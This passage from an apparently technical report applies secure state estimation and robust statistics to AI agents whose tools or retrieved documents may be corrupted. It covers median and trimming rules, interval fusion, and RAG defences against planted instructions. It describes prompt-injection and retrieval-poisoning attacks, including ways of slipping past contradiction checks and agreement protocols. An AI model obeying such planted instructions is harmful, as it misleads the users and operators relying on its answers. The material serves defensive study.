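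The faster convex method can tolerate fewer corrupted sensors than the exhaustive search, because the size of each sensor's response affects its result. It succeeds against every attack on f sensors only if, for any two different states, no f sensors account for half or more of the total change in the readings between them. Suppose five sensors measure a number whose true value is 0, and the first sensor multiplies it by 10. An attacker makes the first sensor read 10, while the others correctly read 0. If the value were 0, one sensor would have to be corrupted, and if it were 1, four would, so the exhaustive search correctly chooses 0. The convex method minimizes the total disagreement with the readings, which is 10 for a value of 0 but only 4 for a value of 1, so it wrongly chooses 1.

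In simulations, the convex method did well but did not reach the theoretical limit. On a random system with 20 sensors, where the limit is 9, it recovered every tested state with up to 5 corrupted sensors. On the electricity network, it always succeeded with up to 4 corrupted sensors, and in more than 90% of trials with up to 12. However, the corrupted sensors were chosen at random in both tests, as were the false values in the first. An attacker who chose both carefully could do more damage.

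No method is likely to be both fast and exact for every system. Mao, Mitra and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of the Secure State-Reconstruction Problem* that reconstructing a system's state when some sensors are corrupted is NP-hard. This means that a fast general algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. They show that such an algorithm could find the solution with the most zeros to any system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

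Finding out how much corruption a system can tolerate is also hard. Naming r sensors whose removal makes a system unobservable proves that it is not r-sparse observable, but there is no known short proof that a system is r-sparse observable. Mao and colleagues show that checking r-sparse observability is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-complete for questions where a "no" is easy to verify. The direct check described by Fawzi and colleagues examines up to 2ⁿ sets of sensors, or about 34 billion for the electricity network.

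Mao and colleagues also identify a large class of systems for which recovery is fast. They split the state into parts, one for each eigenvalue of A. An eigenvalue is a factor by which A stretches or shrinks certain states without changing their direction. If a sensor can observe an eigenvalue, its readings alone are enough to reconstruct that part of the state. When at least 2f + 1 sensors can observe each eigenvalue, at least f + 1 of the reconstructions are correct and therefore agree, so a majority vote finds each part of the state.

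This condition is generally stricter than 2f-sparse observability, but the two are equivalent when each eigenvalue has only one independent eigenvector. This is true of the vehicle, because its only eigenvalue is 1 and A leaves a state unchanged only when the velocity is zero. This eigenvalue is observable only from the position sensors, so the estimator can compute a position and velocity from each one's readings and then take a vote among the results.

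Mao and colleagues give an example of the gap between the two conditions. Three sensors measure one quantity and three measure another, and both quantities grow at the same rate. The system can tolerate one corrupted sensor, but no single sensor can reconstruct both quantities, so the fast condition fails. A separate vote on each quantity would still work. The problem is hard when sensors measure different mixtures of several quantities.

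Other researchers keep the exact search but make it faster. *An Optimal Graph-Search Method for Secure State Estimation* (Luo, Pajic and Zavlanos, 2019) describes a search that labels sensors as attacked or attack-free one at a time, trying the most promising labellings first and returning to the others if those fail. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues, 2019) combines two programs. One selects a possible set of corrupted components, and the other checks whether the remaining data fit the equations. If the data don't fit, the second program looks for a small group of readings that cannot all be uncorrupted, which rules out many other possible sets at once.

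For most agents, search time is not the main obstacle. Six signals have only 64 subsets, which a computer can check almost instantly. Search time could matter for an agent that weighs hundreds of web pages, each bearing on several facts. The hardness proof uses a state that never changes, so it applies to fixed facts as well as to moving machines.

### Do the assumptions hold for an agent?

The negative half of the theorem applies to agents almost unchanged. If two situations would produce different honest signals in at most 2f places, an attacker who can imitate honest signals can make the situations indistinguishable, whether the signals are numbers or text. Al-Eryani notes that the argument holds even for a monitor with a perfect model, unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the attacker's strategy, so a more capable language model cannot overcome this limit. The positive half,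 which guarantees recovery, depends on four assumptions about the world, the attacker and the estimator.

The estimator needs a correct model of the system, meaning the correct A (how the state changes) and C (what honest sensors report in each state). This is a reasonable assumption for a record count that nobody is changing, since the count stays the same and every honest tool should return it. The assumption fails if the storage inventory is a day old, because an honest tool then reports an earlier state. For most text, nobody can write down what an honest source would say in each possible situation, so there is no C to use. The basic model also doesn't allow for mistakes by honest language models.

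Al-Eryani found that when engineers estimate a machine's model from recorded data, an error of a fraction of a percent can change the calculated limit on corrupted sensors by a factor of three. The calculation depends on whether certain combinations of readings are exactly redundant, and a tiny error can make redundant readings look independent.

The tools an agent uses to change the world may also be corrupted. For example, a deletion tool might report success without deleting anything. Showkatbakhsh and colleagues extend the theorem to corrupted actuators, the parts of a machine that carry out commands. If up to f sensors and r actuators may be corrupted, the remaining readings must still determine the state after removing any 2f sensors and treating the inputs to any 2r actuators as unknown. This condition is stricter than the one for corrupted sensors alone, and it still requires a known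 model of what each command does.

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of corrupted signals stays fixed. They argue that taking over a new sensor usually takes much longer than estimating the state, and that an attacker would be unlikely to give up sensors already under control. The assumption remains common. *Sparsity in control problems*, a 2026 survey by Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, concentrates on constant attacks in its discussion of corrupted sensor data.

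Long agent tasks violate this assumption. *AgentSys* (2026) describes how an agent's context window, the text its model reads at each step, accumulates all the agent's earlier reasoning, actions and observations. A planted instruction can therefore corrupt the agent's judgment many steps later, after the tool that returned it has gone back to normal. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists stored memories and partial plans among the features that make agents harder to secure than chatbots. The theorem can still apply if f counts every signal that is corrupted at any point during the task, but f then tends to grow with the task's length. An agent can limit this growth by collecting fresh readings just before an important decision and ignoring older ones.

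Luo and colleagues assume that f, the maximum number of corrupted sensors, is known in advance, as is common in this literature. The sensor readings cannot confirm that this assumption is correct. Suppose a vehicle has three position sensors, its designer has assumed f = 1, and an attacker shifts the readings of two sensors by the same 50 m. Because those two readings agree, the estimator treats the third sensor as the corrupted one and returns the false position without a warning.

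This assumption is also a guess for machines, but engineers can often base it on physical facts, such as which sensors send their readings over an open network. It is harder to defend for an agent, because one false web page can affect several search tools and one stolen password can give access to many services. It may be easier to argue that an attacker cannot reach a particular signal than that an attacker can reach only two signals, and Al-Eryani's result on trusted counters shows how valuable one such argument can be.

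The theorem assumes a trusted estimator, which calculates correctly whatever the readings are. Mao and colleagues state the related assumption that an attacker can affect a sensor's readings only through that sensor's error term. A false reading from one sensor therefore cannot change another sensor's reading or how the estimator combines them.

This assumption fails when an agent's language model combines the signals. An instruction planted in the migration log can tell the model to ignore the other two counts, so one corrupted signal can override two uncorrupted ones. The assumption holds again if fixed code extracts one number from each tool's output and takes the majority, because the code treats an instruction in the log as an invalid reading and never follows it.

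## Which rules for combining numbers survive false readings?

A majority vote over the tools' numbers works only if uncorrupted tools return exactly the same number. But their counts often differ slightly, for instance because other programs add records between queries. Suppose five tools count the records in a busy table and return 99, 100, 101, 102 and 1,000. No number has a majority, although four of the five readings are near 100. The agent needs a rule that can combine unequal numbers without letting one false reading decide the result.

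### The breakdown point

Statisticians measure a rule's resistance to false values by its breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the values that an attacker must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* (Zuo, 2006) gives the breakdown points of three common rules. One false value can move the mean without limit, so its breakdown point is 1/n for n values. A trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest, so the attacker must replace k + 1 values. The median is the middle value after sorting, or the average of the two middle values, and the attacker must replace at least half of the values to move it without limit.

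| Rule | Values an attacker needs, out of five | Result for 99, 100, 101, 102, 1,000 | Result for 99, 100, 101, 1,000, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 280.4 | 460 |
| Mean after trimming one value from each end | 2 | 101 | 400.3 |
| Median | 3 | 101 | 101 |

In the last column, an attacker has also corrupted the tool that returned 102. Trimming one value from each end now leaves 100, 101 and 1,000, so the trimmed mean rises to about 400. The median stays at 101, but a third false reading of 1,000 would move it to 1,000.

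*Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces* (Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa, 2026) notes that, with many values, 1/2 is the best possible breakdown point for any rule whose result rises by 10 when every value rises by 10. This matches the fewer-than-half limit for sensors.

Some authors define the breakdown point as the largest fraction of false values that a rule can tolerate. *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* (2019) uses this definition, which gives 1/3 for the median of three values. Zuo's definition gives 2/3. The difference disappears for large samples, but an agent often has only a few signals. A designer who mistook 2/3 for the tolerable fraction would allow two false counts out of three, when the median can tolerate only one.

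### False values inside the honest range

The breakdown point shows only whether an attacker can cause an unlimited error. It does not measure smaller manipulations, as Bonnet-Weill and colleagues point out. In the example with two false readings, the median of 101 is the largest of the three honest counts. If the attacker had returned 0 twice instead, the median would have been 99, the smallest. When n = 2f + 1, an attacker with f false values can place the median anywhere between the smallest and largest honest values. With fewer false values, this range is narrower. For example, one false value added to 99, 100, 101 and 102 can move the median only between 100 and 101.

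If the true value lies within the honest range, the error is therefore at most the width of that range. Even a small error matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Suppose an agent will delete an old backup once the new copy holds all 1,000,000 records, but the copy holds only 999,990. One honest tool returns 999,990, another counts ten duplicates and returns 1,000,000, and an attacker makes the third also return 1,000,000. The median is 1,000,000, so the agent deletes the old backup even though ten records are missing from the new one.

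Bonnet-Weill and colleagues study a rule that limits the influence of any group of values, even a majority. It chooses the number y that minimizes

(y − x₀)²/L + w₁|y − x₁| + … + wₙ|y − xₙ|

Here x₁ to xₙ are the reported values, the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1, and x₀ is an anchor chosen in advance, such as yesterday's verified count. The constant L limits how far the result can move from the anchor. False values with a total weight of w can move the result by at most L × w. With five equally weighted tools and L = 100, one false value can move the result by at most 20, and five false values can move it at most 50 from the anchor. The drawback is that the rule can also exclude the true value. If the anchor is 100 and the count has risen to 1,000, the result is 150 even when all five tools are correct.

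### The trimming filter

An agent without a trustworthy anchor can use the trimming filter, a trimmed mean that discards as many values from each end as the designer assumes could be corrupted. Ren, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *Secure State Estimation with Byzantine Sensors*, define it by sorting the values from smallest, y₍₁₎, to largest, y₍ₙ₎, and computing

(y₍f+1₎ + … + y₍n−f₎) / (n − 2f)

If at most f of the n values are corrupted and n is at least 2f + 1, the filter's average always lies between the smallest and largest honest values. The filter discards the f largest and f smallest values, so it keeps at least one when n ≥ 2f + 1. For any value v that it keeps, the f values discarded from the top and v itself make f + 1 values that are at least as large as v. At most f of them are corrupted, so at least one is honest, and v is no larger than the largest honest value. The same argument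 from the bottom shows that v is no smaller than the smallest honest value. All the kept values are therefore within the honest range, and so is their average.

The filter may keep a false value and discard honest ones because it does not identify the corrupted tools, but any false value it keeps lies between two honest ones. Lee and colleagues' language models use a similar, one-sided filter when they discard low-scoring answers from their neighbours.

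Trimming makes the result somewhat less accurate when no readings are corrupted. If five readings have independent, normally distributed errors of equal size, trimming one value from each end gives a typical error about 6.5% larger than the plain mean's, and taking the median gives one about 20% larger. With many readings, the median's typical error is about 25% larger than the mean's. The statistician John Tukey introduced trimmed means in 1948, and Zuo describes them as a compromise between the accuracy of the mean and the robustness of the median.

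### Combining intervals

A tool can also report a range, such as "between 96 and 103 records", that is certain to contain the true value unless the tool is faulty. In 1984, Keith Marzullo proposed a rule for combining such intervals to set a computer's clock from several unreliable time sources, and a refined version is part of the protocol that synchronizes clocks over the internet. *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting* (2011) defines the rule for n sensors, of which at most f are faulty. The rule returns the smallest interval containing every point that lies in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals. This result always contains the true value, because at least n − f sensors are not faulty and the true value lies in all of their intervals.

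Suppose four tools report the following intervals, the last one is false, and f = 1.

| Tool | Reported interval |
|---|---|
| A | 96 to 103 |
| B | 99 to 104 |
| C | 95 to 101 |
| D (false) | 100 to 110 |

At least three intervals overlap everywhere from 99 to 103, so Marzullo's rule returns that range. The honest intervals alone would have narrowed it to between 99 and 101. A false interval does the most harm when it overlaps the honest ones; if D had reported 500 to 510 instead, the rule would have returned the narrower range.

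If fewer than a third of the tools are corrupted (n > 3f), the result is no wider than at least one honest interval. Each end of the result lies in at least n − f intervals, so at least n − 2f intervals contain both ends. When n > 3f, n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of those intervals is honest. This guarantee fails when n = 3 and f = 1. For example, two honest tools might report 90 to 100 and 100 to 110, so the true value must be 100. A false interval of 90 to 110 would then widen the result to 90 to 110, twice the width of either honest interval.

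The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, also produces a single best estimate. Each computer in a sensor network collects the intervals from all the sensors and splits the number line into regions according to how many intervals cover them. It discards regions covered by fewer than n − f intervals and averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each midpoint by the number of intervals that cover its region. In the example, three regions remain.

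| Region | Intervals covering it | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 99 to 100 | 3 | 99.5 |
| 100 to 101 | 4 | 100.5 |
| 101 to 103 | 3 | 102 |

The estimate is (3 × 99.5 + 4 × 100.5 + 3 × 102) / 10 = 100.65, and the algorithm also returns the full range from 99 to 103.

*Quantum-Enhanced Distributed Sensor Fusion* (2026) states that the algorithm requires fewer than a third of the sensors to be faulty. It also describes a simpler version that returns the point covered by the most intervals. This version loses the guarantee. In the example, it would choose a point between 100 and 101, although the true value could be 99.5, which all three honest intervals contain.

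The result of Marzullo's rule can also jump when an input barely changes. Take the intervals 90 to 100, 100 to 110 and 95 to 99, with f = 1. The first two touch at 100, so the result is 95 to 100. If the second interval moves up by 0.1, they no longer touch, and the result shrinks to 95 to 99. An alternative by Schmid and Schossmaier, also described in *Doubly Optimal Secure Multicasting*, avoids this jump. Its result runs from the (f + 1)th largest lower end to the (f + 1)th smallest upper end, which is 95 to 100 in both cases. The result still contains the true value, because only the f corrupted intervals can start above that value or end below it.

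*Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) shows that when several computers in a network each combine the intervals, they must trade off the accuracy of each result against agreement between the results. A single agent does not face this trade-off.

### Several quantities at once

Taking a separate median of each quantity works well when the quantities are unrelated, such as the record counts of three different tables. It can fail when the quantities constrain each other, as probabilities that must add up to 1 do. Suppose three tools each assign probabilities to the new copy being complete, incomplete or unreadable, and they report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The median for each possibility is 0, so the combined report is (0, 0, 0). Each entry is a value that some tool reported, but the entries no longer add up to 1, and rescaling can't fix this because they are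 all 0.

*Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example with less extreme reports. Three honest participants hold (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3), and a fourth is corrupted. A method that treats each position separately can settle on (1/6, 1/6, 1/6). Every entry is within the honest range for its position, but the entries add up to 1/2, while those in each honest vector add up to 1.

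They therefore require the result to be a weighted average of the honest reports, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. The set of all such averages is the reports' convex hull. The result then satisfies any linear constraint that every honest report satisfies, such as adding up to 1. Because the combiner can't identify the honest reports, it must choose a point that lies in the convex hull of every possible set of n − f reports. Vaidya and Garg prove that such a point always exists if n is at least (d + 1)f + 1, where d is the number of quantities that can vary independently, and that it may not exist with fewer reports. If participants in a network must all reach the same result, n must also be at least 3f + 1.

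For a single quantity, (d + 1)f + 1 equals 2f + 1, the same as for the trimming filter. Three probabilities that add up to 1 have only two independent values, so tolerating one corrupted report requires four reports. With ten independent quantities, it would require 12. The combiner can find a suitable point by linear programming, a standard optimization method, but the calculation becomes slow when f is large because it must consider every set of n − f reports.

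The geometric median needs fewer reports but offers a weaker guarantee. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports, which for a single quantity is the ordinary median. For the reports (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which does add up to 1. Minsker (2015), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, shows that it always lies in the convex hull of all the reports, including the false ones, so if ordinary code first rejects any report that doesn't add up to 1, the result will add up to 1. But if (0, 0, 1) is the false report, the geometric median gives a probability of 1/3 to a possibility that both honest tools ruled out.

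Minsker also bounds the error. If all but a fraction α of the reports lie within a distance r of the truth, and α is less than 1/2, the geometric median lies within

r × (1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

With two false reports out of five, this is about 1.34r. At α = 0.49 it is about 3.6r, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the share of false reports approaches half. For estimating averages from noisy data, Minsker's bound for the geometric median is tighter than the one for separate medians only when there are many quantities, at least 165 at a 90% confidence level. For a few unrelated quantities, separate medians are the simpler choice.

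### Readings with random noise

Physical sensors usually have random errors with no fixed maximum, which lets an attacker disguise small changes as noise. The standard tool for such readings is the Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the equations of motion and then corrects the prediction using the new readings. It gives more weight to readings with less noise, but an ordinary Kalman filter uses every sensor's readings without checking whether the sensor has been corrupted.

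Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues (2015), in *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise*, run a separate Kalman filter on every set of n − f sensors. With three sensors and f = 1, there are three filters, one for each pair. They compare each set's readings with its filter's predictions over a long window of time. If the mismatches are no larger than noise alone would produce, they use that filter's estimate.

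A set can pass even though it contains a corrupted sensor. Mishra and colleagues show why this does little harm. Their argument is simplest in an earlier version of the work, *Secure State Estimation* (2015), which covers the case of a single number. When n is at least 2f + 1, every set of n − f sensors includes at least one honest one. The mismatch at that sensor is the filter's error plus the sensor's own noise. The attacker cannot know this noise in advance, so over a long window the average squared mismatch is close to the average squared error plus the known variance of the noise. Passing the test therefore limits the filter's error, whatever the corrupted sensors in the set do.

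For systems that are 2f-sparse observable, the method's average squared error is, with high probability, at most slightly larger than that of an uncorrupted filter using the least informative set of n − f sensors. No method can guarantee much better, because an attacker can make f sensors return only zeros, which leaves even an estimator that knows which sensors are corrupted with only the other n − f. The method ignores f good sensors even when none are corrupted. With five equally accurate sensors measuring a fixed quantity, using only four increases the typical error by about 12%, and using only three increases it by about 29%.

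The guarantee covers the average over the window, so it can hold even if the error at one moment is large. That may be acceptable for steering a vehicle, but an agent about to delete a backup needs to be right at that moment. Nakahira and Mo (2018), in *Attack-Resilient H2, H∞, and ℓ1 State Estimator*, can limit the error at every moment by assuming that the noise is bounded. They also run an estimator on each set of n − f sensors, and reject any set whose mismatches are larger than the noise could cause. For each quantity, they then take the midpoint between the smallest and largest remaining estimates. They prove that a bounded error is possible exactly when the system stays "detectable" after removing any 2f sensors, meaning that any part of the state the remaining sensors can't measure must die away by itself. This is a weaker condition than 2f-sparse observability.

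Ren and colleagues study how to estimate a fixed state that n sensors measure repeatedly, with normally distributed noise. The designer chooses a tolerable error δ and tries to make a larger error as unlikely as possible. Their estimator works in four steps.

1. It averages each sensor's readings over time. Ren and colleagues prove that the full sequence of readings would not improve the worst-case result.
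2. For each set of n − f sensors, it finds the states that fit their averages to within some allowed mismatch. These states form an ellipsoid, the equivalent of an ellipse in any number of dimensions.
3. It takes the union of the ellipsoids for all the sets and increases the allowed mismatch until the union only just fits inside a ball of radius δ.
4. It returns the centre of the smallest ball that contains the union, known as the union's Chebyshev centre.

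The probability of an error larger than δ then falls exponentially with the number of rounds of readings, at the fastest rate any estimator can guarantee against the worst attack. If more than f sensors are corrupted, the guaranteed rate is zero.

In a numerical example with four sensors, one of them corrupted, the estimator ignored large false values, but smaller ones biased its estimate. With δ = 1, it removed the attack's effect completely when the attacker shifted the reading by 3 or more. With δ = 3, the shift had to be at least 8.

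When all the sensors measure the same number equally well, the trimming filter has the best guaranteed rate for every δ at once. That rate is δ²(n − 2f)/(2W), where W is the variance of the noise in one reading. The mean of n honest sensors has a rate of δ²n/(2W), so protecting against f corrupted sensors lowers the rate as much as removing 2f honest sensors would.

The filter loses less when nothing is corrupted. The most likely way for its result to be too high by δ is for n − f sensors all to be too high by δ by chance, which gives a rate of δ²(n − f)/(2W). An attacker can supply f of those errors, so only n − 2f honest sensors need to be wrong by chance. The table shows how many honest sensors, combined by a plain mean, would give the same rate.

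| Rule for five equal sensors | Nothing corrupted | One corrupted | Two corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Trimming filter with f = 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Median (trimming filter with f = 2) | 3 | 2 | 1 |

When two of five sensors are corrupted, the median needs about five times as many rounds of readings as the mean of five honest sensors to make a large error equally unlikely. An agent can make up for this by taking more readings only if the noise in each reading is independent. That is realistic for temperatures or network delays, but not for a stored record count.

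## Can conflicting texts be combined with a guarantee?

Much of what an agent reads is text, which has no median. Suppose an agent searches a company's documents to find out which team must approve deleting an old backup, and the documents variously name the legal, finance and support teams. These answers have no order, so the agent can't choose the middle one or trim the extremes. It could take a vote, but a program that compares wording would treat "the legal team" and "Legal has to sign off on deletions" as different answers.

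When a language model reads all the documents together, one corrupted document can also change how the model interprets the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search tool finds passages related to a question and a model answers from them. Mistral-7B answered 69% of questions about recent news correctly when given ten passages, but only 5% when one of the ten contained a planted instruction.

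### Answering from each passage separately

Their defence, RobustRAG, isolates the passages from one another and then combines the answers. The keyword version has four steps.

1. The model answers the question from each passage on its own, or replies "I don't know" if the passage is irrelevant.
2. The software extracts keywords and short phrases from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. Repeating a keyword within an answer does not raise its count.
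3. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches a threshold.
4. The model writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages again.

Secure state estimation assumes that a false reading from one sensor cannot change another's, and isolation restores that assumption. A planted instruction can still control the answer from its own passage, but that answer adds at most one to any keyword's count.

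The threshold is the smaller of α × m and β, where m is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues use α = 0.2 and β = 3, so the threshold is 2 when all ten passages produce an answer.

Suppose two of the ten passages about the backup are corrupted. The other eight all name the legal team, and one of them adds that finance must be informed. The attacker can make both corrupted passages name the support team or both name finance.

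| Threshold | Settings | Keywords kept if both say "support" | Keywords kept if both say "finance" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | α = 0.2, β = 3 | legal, support | legal, finance |
| 3 | α = 0.3, β = 3 | legal | legal, finance |
| 4 | α = 0.4, β = 4 | legal | legal |

The two corrupted passages can inject a new keyword on their own unless the threshold is at least f + 1, which is 3 here. At a threshold of 3, they can still promote a word that one uncorrupted answer mentions. A threshold of 4 prevents this, but it also removes the correct answer if only three uncorrupted passages contain it.

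The threshold also falls when few passages are relevant. If five of the eight uncorrupted passages produce "I don't know", five answers remain, and even α = 0.4 gives a threshold of 2. A designer can prevent this by keeping the threshold at f + 1 or higher, although the software may then find no keyword that qualifies.

A second version of RobustRAG is meant for longer answers, where a list of keywords loses too much information. At each step, the model uses each passage separately to assign a probability to every possible next token. The software adds up each token's probabilities across passages and picks the token with the highest total if it leads the runner-up by more than a set margin. Otherwise, it uses the token the model would choose without any passages.

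Each probability is at most 1, so f corrupted passages can change the lead by at most f. If the eight uncorrupted passages give "legal" a total of 6.5 and "finance" a total of 1, two corrupted passages can cut the lead from 5.5 to 3.5 but cannot reverse it. Falling back on the model's own prediction works for words that follow from the grammar of the sentence, but it gives only a guess for a private fact such as the name of the approving team.

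### What the certificate promises

Xiang and colleagues also calculate how much damage any attacker could do on a given test question. Keywords that reach the threshold through uncorrupted answers alone always remain, while those that would need more than f extra mentions never do. The attacker can choose which of the rest remain. Xiang and colleagues go through every set of keywords that could result, have the model write an answer from each, and certify the question only if all these answers are correct. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

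The table shows their results for Mistral-7B on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages and at most one corrupted.

| Method | Correct, no attack | Correct, planted instruction | Attacker's answer given | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passages together | 69% | 5% | 66% | none |
| Keywords | 71% | 72% | 15% | 38% |
| Next-token predictions | 62% | 57% | 5% | 37% |

The keyword method lost no accuracy under this attack, but the certificate covers only 38% of the questions. On the others, a stronger attack might succeed, or the calculation might be too conservative to certify answers that are in fact safe. Certified accuracy falls as more passages are corrupted and reaches zero when five of the ten are.

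An agent cannot run this calculation on a new question, because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be uncorrupted. The certificate therefore describes how the method performs on a test set and does not guarantee any particular answer in use. It also counts any answer that contains the reference answer as correct, so "legal or support" would pass. The calculation considers only keywords found in uncorrupted answers, so it covers every attack only when the threshold is above f. With the default settings and only five answers, the threshold is 1, so a single corrupted passage can inject a keyword. This may explain some of the cases where the keyword method gave the attacker's answer.

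The guarantee is much stronger when the possible answers are fixed in advance. On multiple-choice versions of the news questions, RobustRAG becomes a majority vote, which always returns the answer that wins among the uncorrupted passages if that answer leads by more than f votes. Certified accuracy on these questions was 71%. An agent can often put its question in this form. For example, it can ask whether each document requires the legal team's approval and allow only "yes", "no" and "not stated" as answers.

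### Finding documents that agree

Keywords lose the connections between words. For instance, "Legal must approve" and "Legal need not approve" share the keyword "legal". *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead. The main model again answers from each document separately, and a second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The software finds the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict one another, breaking ties in favour of documents that the search engine ranked higher. The main model reads those documents together and writes the final answer.

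In the backup example, the eight documents naming the legal team would form the largest set, and no threshold is needed. With up to about 20 documents, a computer can check every set in milliseconds. For larger collections, Shen and colleagues repeatedly draw small samples of documents, favouring higher-ranked ones, and apply the same test to the samples' answers.

They tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, planting an instruction in either the first or the last. The news scores are percentages of correct answers, and the biography scores are ratings out of 100 by another language model.

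| Method | News: no attack | News: first corrupted | News: last corrupted | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: first corrupted | Biographies: last corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents together | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The gain over RobustRAG is largest for biographies, because the model writes them from full documents and not from keywords.

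If the contradiction test made no mistakes and fewer than half the documents were corrupted, the largest set would contain exactly the uncorrupted ones. For an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are corrupted and the test's error rates are low enough. The rate of false contradictions must be below 1/(2h), where h is the number of uncorrupted documents. That limit is 6.25% for eight uncorrupted documents and about 3% for 16, so larger collections need a more accurate test. The model they used for the test labels about 91% of ordinary sentence pairs correctly, and 70% of pairs that people wrote to be difficult. These figures include other kinds of mistake, but they suggest that real tests may not meet the condition.

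The last step also gives up isolation, because the model reads the documents together. Shen and colleagues assume that a corrupted document must produce a deviant answer on its own, since otherwise the attack would achieve nothing. But an attacker could write a document that produces the answer "the legal team" when read alone and also contains an instruction that takes effect only alongside other documents. This document would pass the contradiction test, and the model would then read it with the others.

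### Measuring distance between meanings

Two methods from 2026 again apply the geometry of the median, this time to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that similar meanings get similar numbers. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each passage changes the internal state of a separate model that reads it with the question. It subtracts what all the passages have in common, finds the geometric median of the remaining changes, and discards the passages that lie far from it.

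With one corrupted passage in ten, this cut the attacker's success rate on the Natural Questions dataset from 38% to 3% for Llama-3.1-8B, while accuracy without an attack fell from 78% to 71%. Quan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps only uncorrupted passages if these are the majority and the corrupted ones lie far enough from them. The second condition is an assumption about the embedding model, and an attacker who can query that model may be able to violate it. Attackers who knew the method also had low success rates, but they had no access to the model.

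*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible set of three passages from eight and represents each set as a point. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the points, and passes a weighted average of the passages in the set at the ball's centre to the language model. This requires most sets to contain no corrupted passage, which is stricter than requiring most passages to be uncorrupted. With one corrupted passage, 35 of the 56 sets are clean, but with two, only 20 are.

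In their tests, the attacker's success on Natural Questions fell from 46% to 1% with Mistral-7B. The certificate guarantees much less than this. It bounds how far an attack can rotate the combined embedding, and the average bound in this test was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees. For another model, Vicuna-7B, every average bound under attack exceeded 90 degrees, the angle at which two embeddings have no similarity, so these bounds do not rule out a completely different answer.

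### When do two texts agree?

All these methods need a test of whether two texts agree, and the test works only if honest texts differ less from one another than from corrupted texts. Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, checked this condition with groups of agents that each gave a verdict on a claim and explained their verdict. The corrupted agents gave the same verdict as the honest ones but supported it with false reasoning.

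The condition failed for embeddings of free text. A tenth of the honest explanations lay more than 0.99 radians from the group's centre, while the typical attack lay 0.58 to 0.85 radians away, so no cut-off distance could exclude most attacks and keep nearly all the honest texts. With the cut-off set to reject 5% of honest texts, the embedding test caught at most 8% of attacks. A simpler test, which checked how closely each text's wording matched the others, caught 38% to 80%. It also always gives the same result for the same texts, so different computers can verify that result.

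The format of the answers mattered more than the choice of test. When Xu and colleagues required a stricter output format, the spread among honest texts shrank about twentyfold while the attacks stayed as far away as before, so the condition held. An agent's designer can apply this by making each tool or model fill in fixed fields, such as the approving team and the policy's date, before comparing the answers.

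Comparing agents' explanations makes the verdict no safer than counting their votes. Xu and colleagues prove that whenever enough agents agree in meaning to guarantee a verdict, that verdict already leads by more than f votes, which guarantees it by counting alone. In their experiments, the two rules accepted exactly the same tasks.

Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in their own protocol that a check on the winning verdict's lead would have prevented. Of eight honest agents, five judged the evidence for a claim insufficient and three judged the claim supported. Two corrupted agents joined the minority to make it 5–5. The published rule for ties favoured the minority's verdict, and its five votes were enough for a valid certificate. The researchers now reject ties, which stopped the attack in their tests. But a one-vote lead doesn't guarantee that corrupted agents haven't changed the winner.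 If the honest agents split 4–3–1 among three verdicts, two corrupted agents can make the second-placed verdict win 5–4.

### Answers spread over several documents

Isolation has a serious drawback when no single document contains the answer. Suppose one document contains the rule that whichever team owns the customer database must approve deletions, and another lists finance as the owner. Neither document is enough on its own to identify the approving team. ReliabilityRAG reads documents together at the end, but this does not solve the problem because it first removes every document that produced "I don't know".

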